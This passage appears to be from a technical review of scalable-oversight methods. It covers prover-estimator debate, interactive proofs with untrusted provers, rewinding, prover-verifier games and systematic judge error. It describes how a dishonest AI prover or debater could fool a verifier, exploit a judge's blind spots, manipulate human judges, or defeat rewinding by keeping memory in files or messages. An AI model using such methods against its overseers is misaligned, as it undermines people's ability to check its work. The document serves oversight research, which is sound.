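*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses this observation to design a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

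Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false. He can still maintain that the main claim is false, because he holds that exactly one sub-claim is false. Whichever one Alice chooses is almost certainly true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by one percentage point. If Alice does the same at the next level, he is off by a hundredth of a point. Her reward is proportional to his error, so obfuscation gains her almost nothing.

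A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. If all 100 sub-claims are true, he can give each a 1% chance of being false and insist that the main claim is false. He is badly wrong about the main claim but only slightly wrong about each sub-claim. The protocol can distinguish the two cases only if small errors about the sub-claims cannot add up to a large error about the main claim.

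Stability makes this condition exact. Suppose the answers to the sub-claims change at random, so that each is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its verdict then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, for every ε and however the changes are correlated. An earlier version of the paper defined stability by the conditional probabilities of sub-claims, given the answers to others, and its main theorem did not hold. The July 2026 version corrects this by using the overall probability that each sub-claim is wrong.

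For example, suppose the claim is that most studies find a certain drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all studies would have to change sides. Picking that sixth at random from the two-thirds in favour disturbs any one study the least, since each then has a 1/4 chance of changing. Changes with ε = 1/4 can therefore overturn the verdict every time, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all of its 100 sub-claims to be true, changing one at random is enough to overturn it. Each sub-claim then has a 1/100 chance of changing, so ρ = 100.

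Each round also tests Bob's new estimates against his earlier ones. Suppose he said that a claim was 20% likely, but his estimates for its sub-claims imply 60%. Alice earns a reward if she had said that 20% was too low, and loses the same amount if she had said it was too high. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's estimates.

The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round. A dishonest Bob can spread his error over the sub-claims, so the largest error Alice can pursue may shrink by a factor of ρ at each level. The growing rewards offset this, and he can't gain by lying early and telling the truth later.

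The paper proves completeness and soundness for a debate of depth d, which is the number of times Alice splits a claim:

- **Completeness.** If Alice is honest, can answer every sub-claim and has a ρ-stable argument, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** Whatever Alice does, some Bob with a limited amount of extra computation can hold her average reward to the share of questions she answers correctly times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small amount η that shrinks as Bob spends more.

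Soundness doesn't require stability, so an argument for a false claim loses on average even when it is unstable. But an unstable argument for a true claim may also lose. The protocol therefore tends to err by rejecting good work, which is usually safer than accepting false claims.

Together, the two results imply that honesty gets a higher reward than lying, but only slightly. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 5, an honest Alice can count on a reward of 1/4,096, on a scale where the final round is worth up to 1. If she lies on a tenth of the questions, she loses only a tenth of that. At a depth of 10, the reward falls to about 1/4,000,000. Training has to detect these small differences from individual debates whose results vary much more.

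The conditions become stricter in the same way. The theorem guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if her arguments are unstable on at most 0.01/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. The same limit applies to questions with sub-claims she can't answer. With ρ = 4 and depth d = 5, the limit is about two questions in a million.

Bob's computation also grows as 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The protocol therefore suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time. A claim about what most of a hundred studies found would first have to be broken into claims about smaller groups of studies.

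The guarantee has two further limits. It holds on average over questions, so Alice may still win with a wrong answer to a particular one. It also assumes that Bob can adapt to Alice's strategy, which in training would mean updating him several times for each update to her.

### Sampling by sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removes these two limits with a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states which of them are true. If the conclusion depends too delicately on the sub-claims, Bob shows this and Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks one sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way. After d rounds, the judge checks the remaining claim.

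In the drug example, suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the studies are in favour when there is no majority. She must have misreported at least a sixth of all the studies. Bob picks at random from her two-thirds, so he finds a false report at least a quarter of the time. If she had claimed a majority of 50 out of 99, a single false report could be enough to create that majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He would instead reject the argument as too sensitive, provided the limit on ρ is below 50.

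The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, the smallest total weight that can be distributed over an argument's sub-claims so that any set whose reversal would change the verdict has a total weight of at least 1. It equals the stability ρ. Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing her false answers would change the verdict, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1 out of at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

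The same argument applies at each level, so Bob reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If the judge makes no mistakes, an honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument always wins. These guarantees hold for every individual question, and whatever the other debater does, each debater's best strategy is to be honest.

Bob also needs much less skill than in the original proposal, because he only has to know how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are false. Where that dependence follows an explicit rule, such as a majority, an ordinary program could work out the weights and do the sampling. The judge must still be able to confirm that the sub-claims, if true, support the conclusion, and Li and colleagues assume that this step is easy.

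One run of the debate catches a false claim only occasionally, so the debate has to be repeated. The table shows how many runs are needed for a 99.9% chance of catching a false claim at least once when every step of the argument is a majority over many sub-claims.

| Share of sub-claims that Alice says are true | ρ | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 52 | 218 | 7,070 |
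| 67% | 4 | 439 | 7,070 | 7.2 million |
| 55% | 11 | 9,200 | 1.1 million | 180 billion |

For a given argument, the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the target error, as a threshold condition requires. Halving the number of missed lies in the middle row at depth 5 takes about 700 more runs. But each extra level multiplies the number of runs by ρ. Von Neumann's circuits stop errors from growing by correcting them at every level, while nothing in this debate offsets the factor of ρ. Extra depth requires no more runs only when ρ is 1, which happens when each sub-claim would be enough by itself to support the conclusion.

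The number of samples a debate needs can be small compared with the length of the argument. A tree with 99 sub-claims at each step and a depth of 5 has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, but with ρ = 4 the debate needs to sample only about 7,000 of them. If such a tree grows a thousandfold by getting deeper, the number of samples grows about eightfold. When every sub-claim is necessary, however, ρ equals the number of sub-claims, and random sampling is no better than checking everything. This is the case for the prime-counting argument and most mathematical proofs.

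Li and colleagues assume a judge who gives each question one fixed answer. Random errors would be a problem because Alice faces the judge in so many runs. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 5, Bob may catch a liar in only one run out of 1,024. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would lose about ten of the 1,024 runs, so a single loss would no longer be evidence of a lie.

Having several judges vote on each final claim would solve this if their errors were independent. If seven judges each err 1% of the time, their majority is wrong about once in three million claims, so an honest Alice would get through all 7,070 runs with a probability of 99.8%. The number of judges per claim needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of runs. So random noise in the judge adds modestly to the work required, most of which comes from the sensitivity and depth of the argument.

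### Why a cleverer protocol would not help

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this type can do much better. If every step of an argument has sensitivity at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different, any method that gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − δ needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ answers from the oracle. For an error probability δ of 1%, this is 98% of ρᵈ. The bound holds even if the checker sees the whole tree at once, has an honest Bob to help and can choose each question based on earlier answers.

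However the checker spreads a limited number of questions over the bottom of the tree, there is always some set of claims that would change the verdict if wrong but gets only a small share of the checking, at most 1/ρᵈ. If the errors are in that set, the checker will probably miss them.

The bound counts the questions Bob answers from his own knowledge of human judgement, as well as those that reach a person. It is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, which can settle the same kind of argument with a single human judgement because Bob searches the entire argument himself. He can't do that when the argument is too large.

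The bound assumes that human judgement is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn the judge's answer to a question is to ask. Proof systems for ordinary computation do much better by using the internal structure of the computation they check. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same for human judgement, but they leave open the possibility of relaxing the assumption in some other way.

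### Debate with weaker judges in practice

Experiments with language models have mostly tested shorter and simpler debates. Some earlier ones found large gains, but often when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In that setting, debate helps partly by giving the judge evidence from the text, and the gains shrank when the judge could read it too.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges that could see everything but were less able than the debaters. A proposer wrote a solution and argued for it, then the same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend a position it thought was false. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer.

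The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with known answers. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last column of the table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

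| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Verdicts the judge had checked, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
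| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs. In those three, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions (α) fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected correct ones (β) stayed about the same. This is the kind of improvement an overseer would want most. The first gain in the table depended partly on the judge's instructions, and was 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

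Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two pairs that did not gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic. With only five pairs, it is hard to separate these explanations from each other or from a general difference in ability.

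The gain was also limited. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own. The judge had in effect adopted the critic's verdict, so the debate was about as reliable as its most reliable participant. This is consistent with the theory, which requires an able opponent, but it isn't evidence that debate can make a system much more reliable than any of its parts.

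Later rounds added almost nothing. In the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time when it saw only the opening statements. But in the theory, the later rounds matter most, because they narrow a huge argument down to one claim. The difference probably comes from the tasks, since a judge that can read a whole program and a specific objection to it doesn't need a long search. For tasks like these, one independent critique is about as good as a full debate and takes less compute.

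Debate can also make a judge worse. In one part of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.07). But the two models were almost equally accurate before the debate, so a judge's initial accuracy alone may be a poor guide to how debate will affect its judgments.

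These judges lacked ability, and the debaters were not trying to exploit them. Nobody had trained the critics in Elasky and colleagues' study to win, and they were free to agree with a solution. They mostly erred by failing to object to a wrong answer. Debaters trained to win might learn to exploit the judge's blind spots, as models trained against other flawed verifiers have done.

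## What can a verifier learn from a single untrusted prover?

Debate assumes that one of the two debaters is honest and able to find the other's lies. An overseer who trusts none of the available models can't assume this. Interactive proofs, introduced in 1985 by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff and separately by Babai, address this harder case. A weak verifier questions one powerful prover, who may say anything to get a false claim accepted.

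### Questions a liar can only guess

In a standard example, a colour-blind verifier has two balls that look identical to them, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier holds the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same, any prover has to guess and is right only half the time. A lying prover therefore passes 20 rounds with a probability of about one in a million, and 40 rounds with a probability of about one in a trillion.

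A protocol's soundness error is the highest probability of any prover getting a false claim accepted. This is the worst-case false-acceptance rate α†, but here a mathematical argument bounds it, so it doesn't have to be measured. If an honest prover always passes, any soundness error s below 1 falls to sᵏ after k rounds.

If an honest prover sometimes fails, the verifier can count passes. Accepting a claim when most rounds pass works if s is below ½ and an honest prover passes more than half the time. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, use a weaker condition and call a protocol valid if the probabilities of rejecting a true claim and of accepting a false one add up to less than 1. In the notation used so far, this means β > α†. The critical likelihood ratio is again 1, but now the guarantee holds against the worst possible prover.

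An interactive proof therefore satisfies the threshold condition even against an adversarial prover, which no panel of AI reviewers is guaranteed to do. The verifier faces the same prover in every round, and the prover remembers earlier rounds, but the rounds are still independent because the verifier's coin tosses are independent.

The verifier must also carry out its own part correctly. If the colour-blind verifier misremembers the swap 1% of the time, an honest prover passes 20 rounds only 82% of the time and 40 rounds only 67% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calculates which numbers of rounds keep both false rejections and false acceptances low enough. In one example, a person checks the product of two large matrices by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector. This takes far less work than redoing the multiplication and exposes a wrong product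 at least half the time. With assumed figures for how demanding each task is, five such checks meet both error targets, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort does not.

Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time verifier can check any claim in PSPACE with a single prover, so one prover is in principle as useful as two debaters. His verifier rewrites the computation as a claim about polynomials and tests that claim at random points, where a false claim almost always fails.

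### When the computation consults a person

Shamir's method needs a complete description of every step. If some steps depend on a person's judgement of whether a contract clause is fair, no formula gives the answer, so the verifier has nothing to rewrite. Theorists treat the person as an oracle and say that a proof system relativises if it works for every oracle. Shamir's does not relativise, but the corresponding result for debate does, which is a large part of debate's appeal to them. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute as saying an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

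Chen and colleagues also report a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) that no single-prover proof can work for every computation that uses an oracle. Suppose a contract passes only if a human expert would accept all of its 10,000 clauses, and one clause is bad. The prover can lie about only that clause. A verifier that checks 5,000 clauses at random misses the lie half the time. In a debate, an honest opponent would point out the bad clause.

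### Spot checks for robust computations

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by considering only ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. To defend a wrong output, a prover then has to falsify more than that fraction of the answers, which random checks can detect.

For example, suppose a report contains 10,000 statements and is acceptable if at least 90% are accurate, but only 85% are. To get the report accepted, the prover has to lie about at least 500 statements, or 5%. The probability that k random checks all miss these lies is at most 0.95ᵏ. The table shows how many checks bring this probability below two targets.

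| Share of answers a liar must falsify | Checks for one in a thousand | Checks for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 132 |
| 5% | 135 | 270 |
| 1% | 688 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 6,905 | 13,809 |

The number of checks does not depend on the report's length, so ten million statements need no more checks than 10,000. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, which miss a lying prover at most 13.5% of the time. The verifier can repeat the protocol to reduce the error further.

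Spot checks are not enough by themselves. The prover must not be able to change its answers once it knows which ones the verifier will check, and the verifier needs to know that the answers really lead to the claimed output. The protocol deals with both problems:

1. The prover runs the whole computation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. Finding a different list with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.
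2. Using a protocol that Kilian published in 1992, the prover shows that it knows a list which matches the fingerprint and produces the claimed output. The verifier doesn't have to read the list.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

This version is secure only against provers who can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that withstands provers with unlimited computing power, but it requires much more work from the verifier. It also needs more questions to the oracle when later questions depend on earlier answers.

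The oracle in these proofs is a fixed function, so it always gives the same answer to the same question, but people are less consistent. If a repeated question gets a different answer 2% of the time, an honest prover gets through 135 checks without a mismatch only about 7% of the time, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatches. It then needs roughly 650 checks to distinguish an honest prover's 2% mismatch rate from a liar's rate of about 7%, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error either way. Random inconsistency therefore increases the number of checks needed but doesn't remove the guarantee.

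Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because a verdict that hinges on a few error-prone judgements means little. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. Redundancy helps with scattered mistakes, but it helps less against a liar, who can put all the false answers in one place. Suppose nine people judge each of the contract's 10,000 clauses, and the contract passes only if every clause does. The prover now has to falsify only five of the 90,000 answers, or one in 18,000, an even smaller share than before. Chen and colleagues leave a precise theory of robustness through redundancy as an open question.

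### Robustness and sensitivity

Robustness is closely related to fractional block sensitivity, the quantity ρ from the previous section that determined the resources debate requires. If every set of answers that could overturn a verdict contains more than a fraction ε of all the answers, then weighting all the answers equally, with a total weight of 1/ε, gives each such set a weight of at least 1. So ρ is at most 1/ε.

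The reverse is not true, because ρ allows unequal weights. If a verdict depends on only one of 10,000 answers, ρ is 1, yet changing that answer overturns the verdict. A verifier who knows which answer matters can check it directly, while one who samples evenly will probably miss it.

This difference grows with the depth of the argument. In a tree of majority votes five levels deep, where two-thirds of the sub-claims are true at each step, debate needs about 7,000 runs to catch a false claim with 99.9% probability, as calculated earlier. A single prover can overturn the verdict by misstating a sixth of the sub-claims at every level, or one in 7,776 of the claims at the bottom, so uniform sampling needs about 54,000 checks to reach the same probability.

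### One question to a well-structured oracle

Chen and colleagues' other protocol does not require robustness and asks the oracle only one question. It works if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree over a large finite field (a number system with finitely many elements). Two different polynomials of degree at most D can agree at no more than D points, so a polynomial that gives even one false answer differs from the true one almost everywhere.

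The prover encodes its list of questions as a polynomial G and its list of answers as a polynomial F, commits to both, and proves that they lead to the claimed output. The verifier then picks a random point u, sends the question G(u) to the oracle, and compares the reply with F(u). If the computation has a million gates, the oracle's degree is 1,000 and the field has 2¹²⁸ elements, a prover that has falsified even one answer passes this check with probability at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

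However, G(u) is an arbitrary element of the field and almost never a question that anyone would normally ask. If the oracle represents a database, it can answer such a question, because a standard formula extends the database to these points, but a person cannot. The protocol therefore suits computations that look things up in a large, known collection of data. Li and colleagues' lower bound on the number of questions does not apply here, because the oracle is no longer a black box.

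Both protocols also assume that the verifier has a description of the computation, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. There may be no such description for work that people don't know how to do. Chen and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with determining which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

### Rewinding the prover

In the spot-check protocol, the fingerprint stops the prover from changing its answers after seeing the verifier's questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) achieves the same thing without cryptography. The method relies on the overseer running the AI model on its own machine, where it can save and restore the model's state.

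Once the prover has worked out its list of answers, the verifier saves the prover's state. It asks for one entry, then restores the saved state before asking for each of the others. The prover can't adapt a reply to the other questions, because each reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question. The replies are therefore as consistent as if the prover had written the list down in advance.

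For an ε-robust computation, the verifier asks the oracle a number of questions proportional to 1/ε and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier can then reset the prover to its initial state and repeat the check with new random choices. Thirteen runs reduce the probability of accepting a false claim to below one in a million, because the verifier chooses its questions at random and no list of answers can defend a false claim against most of them.

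The guarantee fails if the prover has any memory that the verifier does not restore. A model that can write to a file, edit a web page or send a message to another running copy could record which questions it has already answered. The saved state must also include the prover's source of random numbers. A human oracle could leak information too, if remembering earlier questions affects their answers. The method therefore suits a model in a sealed environment much better than an agent with access to email and the internet.

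Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a task based on Irving and colleagues' debate about handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier like the judge in that debate. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and accepted a given digit if the classifier labeled more than half of the sets as that digit.

The number of sets ranged from 256 to 2²⁶, or about 67 million. At every size, changing the verdict required changing about 31% of the answers in the median case, so the number of checks hardly grew. The verifier needed a median of about 76 questions to the oracle to keep its chance of error to at most one in a trillion. Running the largest computation directly would take about 840,000 times as many questions.

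With more than about seven million sets, the verifier's work took less time than running the computation itself, and at the largest size it took about an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as the computation. Both comparisons put the protocol at a disadvantage, because Guan and colleagues had stored the classifier's answers in advance, so each question was just a table lookup. A real judgement would take far longer. However, they counted saving and restoring the prover as taking no time, which would not be true for a large model.

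The task did not need a prover because, as Guan and colleagues point out, the verifier could have estimated the majority by drawing about as many random sets itself. They also selected 50 images for which the verdict was fairly robust. The experiment is good evidence that the protocol can run on very large computations with few resources, but it shows little about how many oversight tasks are robust enough for the protocol.

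A second experiment took an existing proof system for ordinary computations and replaced its cryptography with rewinding, which made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. One reason is that a cheating prover in the cryptographic version can keep trying in private until it finds a proof that passes, so that version needs a much larger safety margin. A rewound prover gets only one attempt per run, and the verifier sees it.

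### Verifiers that learn what to check

In all of these protocols, people designed the checks and proved that they work. Nobody knows how to do this for much of the work that AI models do, and the alternative is to train a verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) began this line of research with small neural networks. The verifier is rewarded for correct answers, while the prover is rewarded when the verifier outputs "yes", whether or not that is correct. The hope is that the verifier learns to rely only on what it can check.

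Whether this works depends on who chooses a strategy first. Anil and colleagues analysed eight orders of play and asked whether an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy, guarantees a sound and complete protocol.

| Order of play | Does an equilibrium guarantee a sound and complete protocol? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier before prover, with the problem revealed after the verifier's choice | Yes | Nothing |
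| Both at once, before seeing the problem | No | The verifier ignores the prover, and neither can change this alone |
| Prover, then verifier, then the problem | No | The prover's messages carry no information |
| Any order in which the verifier chooses after seeing the problem | No | The verifier gives the right answer without learning to check anything |

A verifier that chooses first has to prepare for the prover's best response, which means keeping α† low. This verifier-first game is hard to train in practice, so Anil and colleagues trained the players as if they chose at the same time and then tested the result.

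In one test, the verifier had to name the colour of a plus sign in a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares but could see only part of the grid. The prover told it where to look and always argued for the same colour. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and continued to optimise the prover against it. On a 0-to-1 scale of resistance to false claims, the verifier scored 1.0 against this prover and 0.99 when they optimised the prover's messages directly. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0.0 in both cases, so its accuracy with that prover was little evidence that it could resist false claims.

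Hammond and Adam-Day later found that the theorem for verifiers who choose first holds only under certain restrictions, such as requiring the prover to always send the same message for the same problem. Without these restrictions, some games have a sound protocol, but reaching an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding one. They suggest letting the prover and verifier exchange many messages, which in theory expands the class of problems a single prover can prove from NP to PSPACE.

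A verifier can be trained for a low average error or a low worst-case error. Low worst-case error is the right aim against an adversary, but training can measure it only on the available examples, and an exploit may lie outside them.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. One model played two provers on grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model was the verifier. The first model earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when instructed to be helpful and with wrong ones when instructed to be sneaky. Training ran for several rounds, and in each the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including those from earlier rounds.

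The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues measured this by training new sneaky provers against each verifier and counting the training steps each prover needed to find a reliable exploit. A verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained exploitable until the fourth round. No attack on a verifier trained with a hundredth succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not grow more robust, perhaps because a similar prover can predict its mistakes more easily.

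Training with a verifier also helped human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became more accurate but harder for the contractors to judge. After training with a verifier, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as at the start and considerably more accurate, though less accurate than with training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The contractors got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes over successive rounds, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

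These results come from 2024 models and a single set of easy problems, and training required the correct answer to every problem. They also measure how much effort an exploit takes, which does not bound α†. An attack that fails for 8,000 steps might succeed after 80,000, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover.

### Does repetition help a learned verifier?

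Running a trained verifier again on the same solution tests nothing new, unlike another round of an interactive proof, which uses a new random question. If the solution exploits a flaw the verifier has learned, it will pass again, as Li and Hai's measurements of repeated judgements suggest. Using verifiers from different rounds of training may not help much either. Kirchner and colleagues started each one from the same initial model, so the verifiers could share that model's flaws.

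*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* accepts a model as a verifier only if its chance of passing a false claim is bounded for every strategy the prover could use. The paper also reports simulations in which one language model questioned another about answers to difficult science and general-knowledge questions. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two stress tests, the verifier rejected most attempts by a prover instructed to defend a wrong answer. This is encouraging, but it covers only the strategies that the provers tried.

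Repeated checks by a learned verifier can still help if the questions it checks are chosen at random. Suppose a model replaces the human expert in the spot checks above, where a liar has to falsify 5% of the answers, and the model would miss false answers to a fixed 3% of the questions. The liar can put some of the false answers there, but at least 2% of all answers will be false and detectable. Finding one with 99.9% probability takes 342 checks, compared with 135 for the expert. If the model would miss false answers to 5% or more of the questions, the liar can put all the false answers there, and no number of checks will find one.

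Another option is to train only the prover. *Self-proving models*, which Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2024, learn to convince a fixed, handwritten verifier. If the training goes badly, the model fails to prove some correct answers, but the bound on false acceptances still holds because it is a theorem about the verifier that applies to every prover. So far, this approach covers only computations that already have an interactive proof.

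## What if the judge is systematically wrong?

Most guarantees for debate and interactive proofs do not protect against a judge who makes the same mistake every time. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) notes that Anthropic and his own team at the UK AI Security Institute both regard systematic human error as a weak point of debate, and he proposes a partial remedy.

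### Why asking again does not help

Suppose a judge is right about one claim 90% of the time, a second 60% of the time and a third 40% of the time. If the judge considers each claim 101 times and we take the majority answer, that answer is almost always right for the first claim and right 98% of the time for the second, but right only 2% of the time for the third. Average accuracy rises from 63% to 67%, and more repetition would not raise it further.

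Repetition replaces a judge's varying answers with the judge's settled opinion, so it leaves an error floor, as a panel with shared mistakes does.

### An allowance for errors in unknown places

Debate is a less laborious substitute for a long procedure that consults a human judge many times. If the judge is systematically wrong about some questions, the procedure itself has to avoid relying on the judge's answers to them. Irving considers this a lot to require. He instead assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. He then changes the debate so that errors at this rate cannot affect the result.

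Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it, as before. But Bob may now choose up to a fraction ε of the questions, and whenever the debate needs the judge's answer to one of them, he can replace it with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds if the judge's answers are wrong on a fraction ε of the questions, like the robust computations in the previous section.

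For example, suppose Alice's claim depends on 1,000 questions and is true if the correct answer to at least 600 of them is "yes". With ε = 5%, Bob can overwrite 50 answers, so Alice wins only if the judge says "yes" at least 650 times. If the judge is wrong about at most 50 questions, Bob could have overwritten those answers with the correct ones. So a claim that still holds after Bob's best attempt to defeat it must be true, whichever questions the judge got wrong.

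Some true claims will fail this test. If 680 of the correct answers are "yes" and the judge gets 50 of those wrong, Alice starts with 630 and Bob cuts that to 580. She is certain to win only if at least 700 of the correct answers are "yes", so her argument needs a margin of 2ε, half for the judge's errors and half for Bob's changes. If her claim requires every answer to be "yes", Bob wins by changing one. The method therefore suits claims about broad patterns of evidence much better than proofs or contracts, where one bad step can decide the outcome.

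Bob can't write down his choice for every possible question in advance, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the question under debate. Cliff decides which of the judge's answers to reject. Restoring the saved copy before each use keeps his decisions consistent, as with the rewound prover described earlier. A random sample of questions then shows whether Cliff rejects more than his allowance.

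This requires Cliff to work out a great deal before the debate starts. Irving would prefer to build up Cliff's choices during the debate, but he doesn't know how, because different branches of an argument can involve overlapping questions to the judge. He is also unsure how much of the guarantee still holds if the debaters have limited computing power. Bob could then defend Alice's opponents only against sets of errors that he can describe efficiently.

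### Which questions does ε cover?

The assumption that a judge is wrong about 1% of questions means little without specifying how often each question comes up. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally face from those trained debaters put to the judge, which may be very different.

Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally face. If debaters learn which questions these are and draw half of their own from them, the judge will be wrong half the time. More generally, if no question comes up in debates more than C times as often as it normally does (C is 50 in this example), an ordinary error rate of ε becomes at most C × ε.

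An overseer can observe which questions the debaters ask and measure ε on those, but the measurement would be out of date if the questions changed as training continued. The overseer may not know the distribution of ordinary questions either. Irving points out that the limit ε is an assumption on both distributions.

The debaters may also be able to increase the judge's error rate. In a comment on the proposal, Roger Dearnaley argued that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or manipulated. Manipulation can produce errors in a direction the manipulator chooses, whereas errors from tiredness may be fairly random. An estimate of ε could therefore be too low if it was measured on rested people whom nobody was trying to influence.

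### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, raised two objections. The first is that measuring ε requires correct answers to compare with the judge's, and there is no source of correct answers for many of the questions people would want to ask.

Irving gave two replies. People can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on teams of experts with plenty of time. If the overseer also knows the distribution of questions, which is hard, comparing ordinary judgements with these better ones gives some information about ε. Otherwise, the overseer could raise ε until debate stops making useful progress on the task and then reduce it slightly, though Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

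The first reply helps with errors that experts can find. If ordinary judges disagree with an expert team on 4% of questions and the experts are wrong about 2%, the ordinary judges are wrong about between 2% and 6%. But the experts' error rate has to be estimated separately, and errors that both groups share never appear as disagreements. The second reply finds the largest ε that the method can tolerate, which may be smaller than the judge's real error rate.

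In the analogy behind Wei Dai's second objection, an oracle that knows whether any given computer program eventually stops replaces the person, and the debate is about one program that Alice cannot analyse herself. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all possible programs. Bob can therefore overwrite every relevant answer and stay within his allowance, so Alice can't use the oracle at all. The objection assumes that Bob chooses which answers to overwrite after seeing the question, which seems to be how the version with Cliff works.

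Irving's reply did not address this analogy, which points to a serious difficulty. Suppose there are 1,000 possible arguments, each of which depends on 1,000 questions of its own. If ε is 1% of the million questions, Bob can overwrite 10,000 answers, ten times as many as any one argument uses, so he wins every debate.

The overseer could instead limit Bob to ten answers, which is 1% of the questions in the current argument. But this is safe only if the judge is wrong about at most 1% of the questions in every argument. If the judge misunderstands a few subjects completely, all the errors could fall in ten of the 1,000 arguments. The judge's average error rate would still be 1%, but the guarantee would fail for those ten. People's mistakes often cluster by subject, because one false belief affects many related answers.

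### Programs that correct themselves

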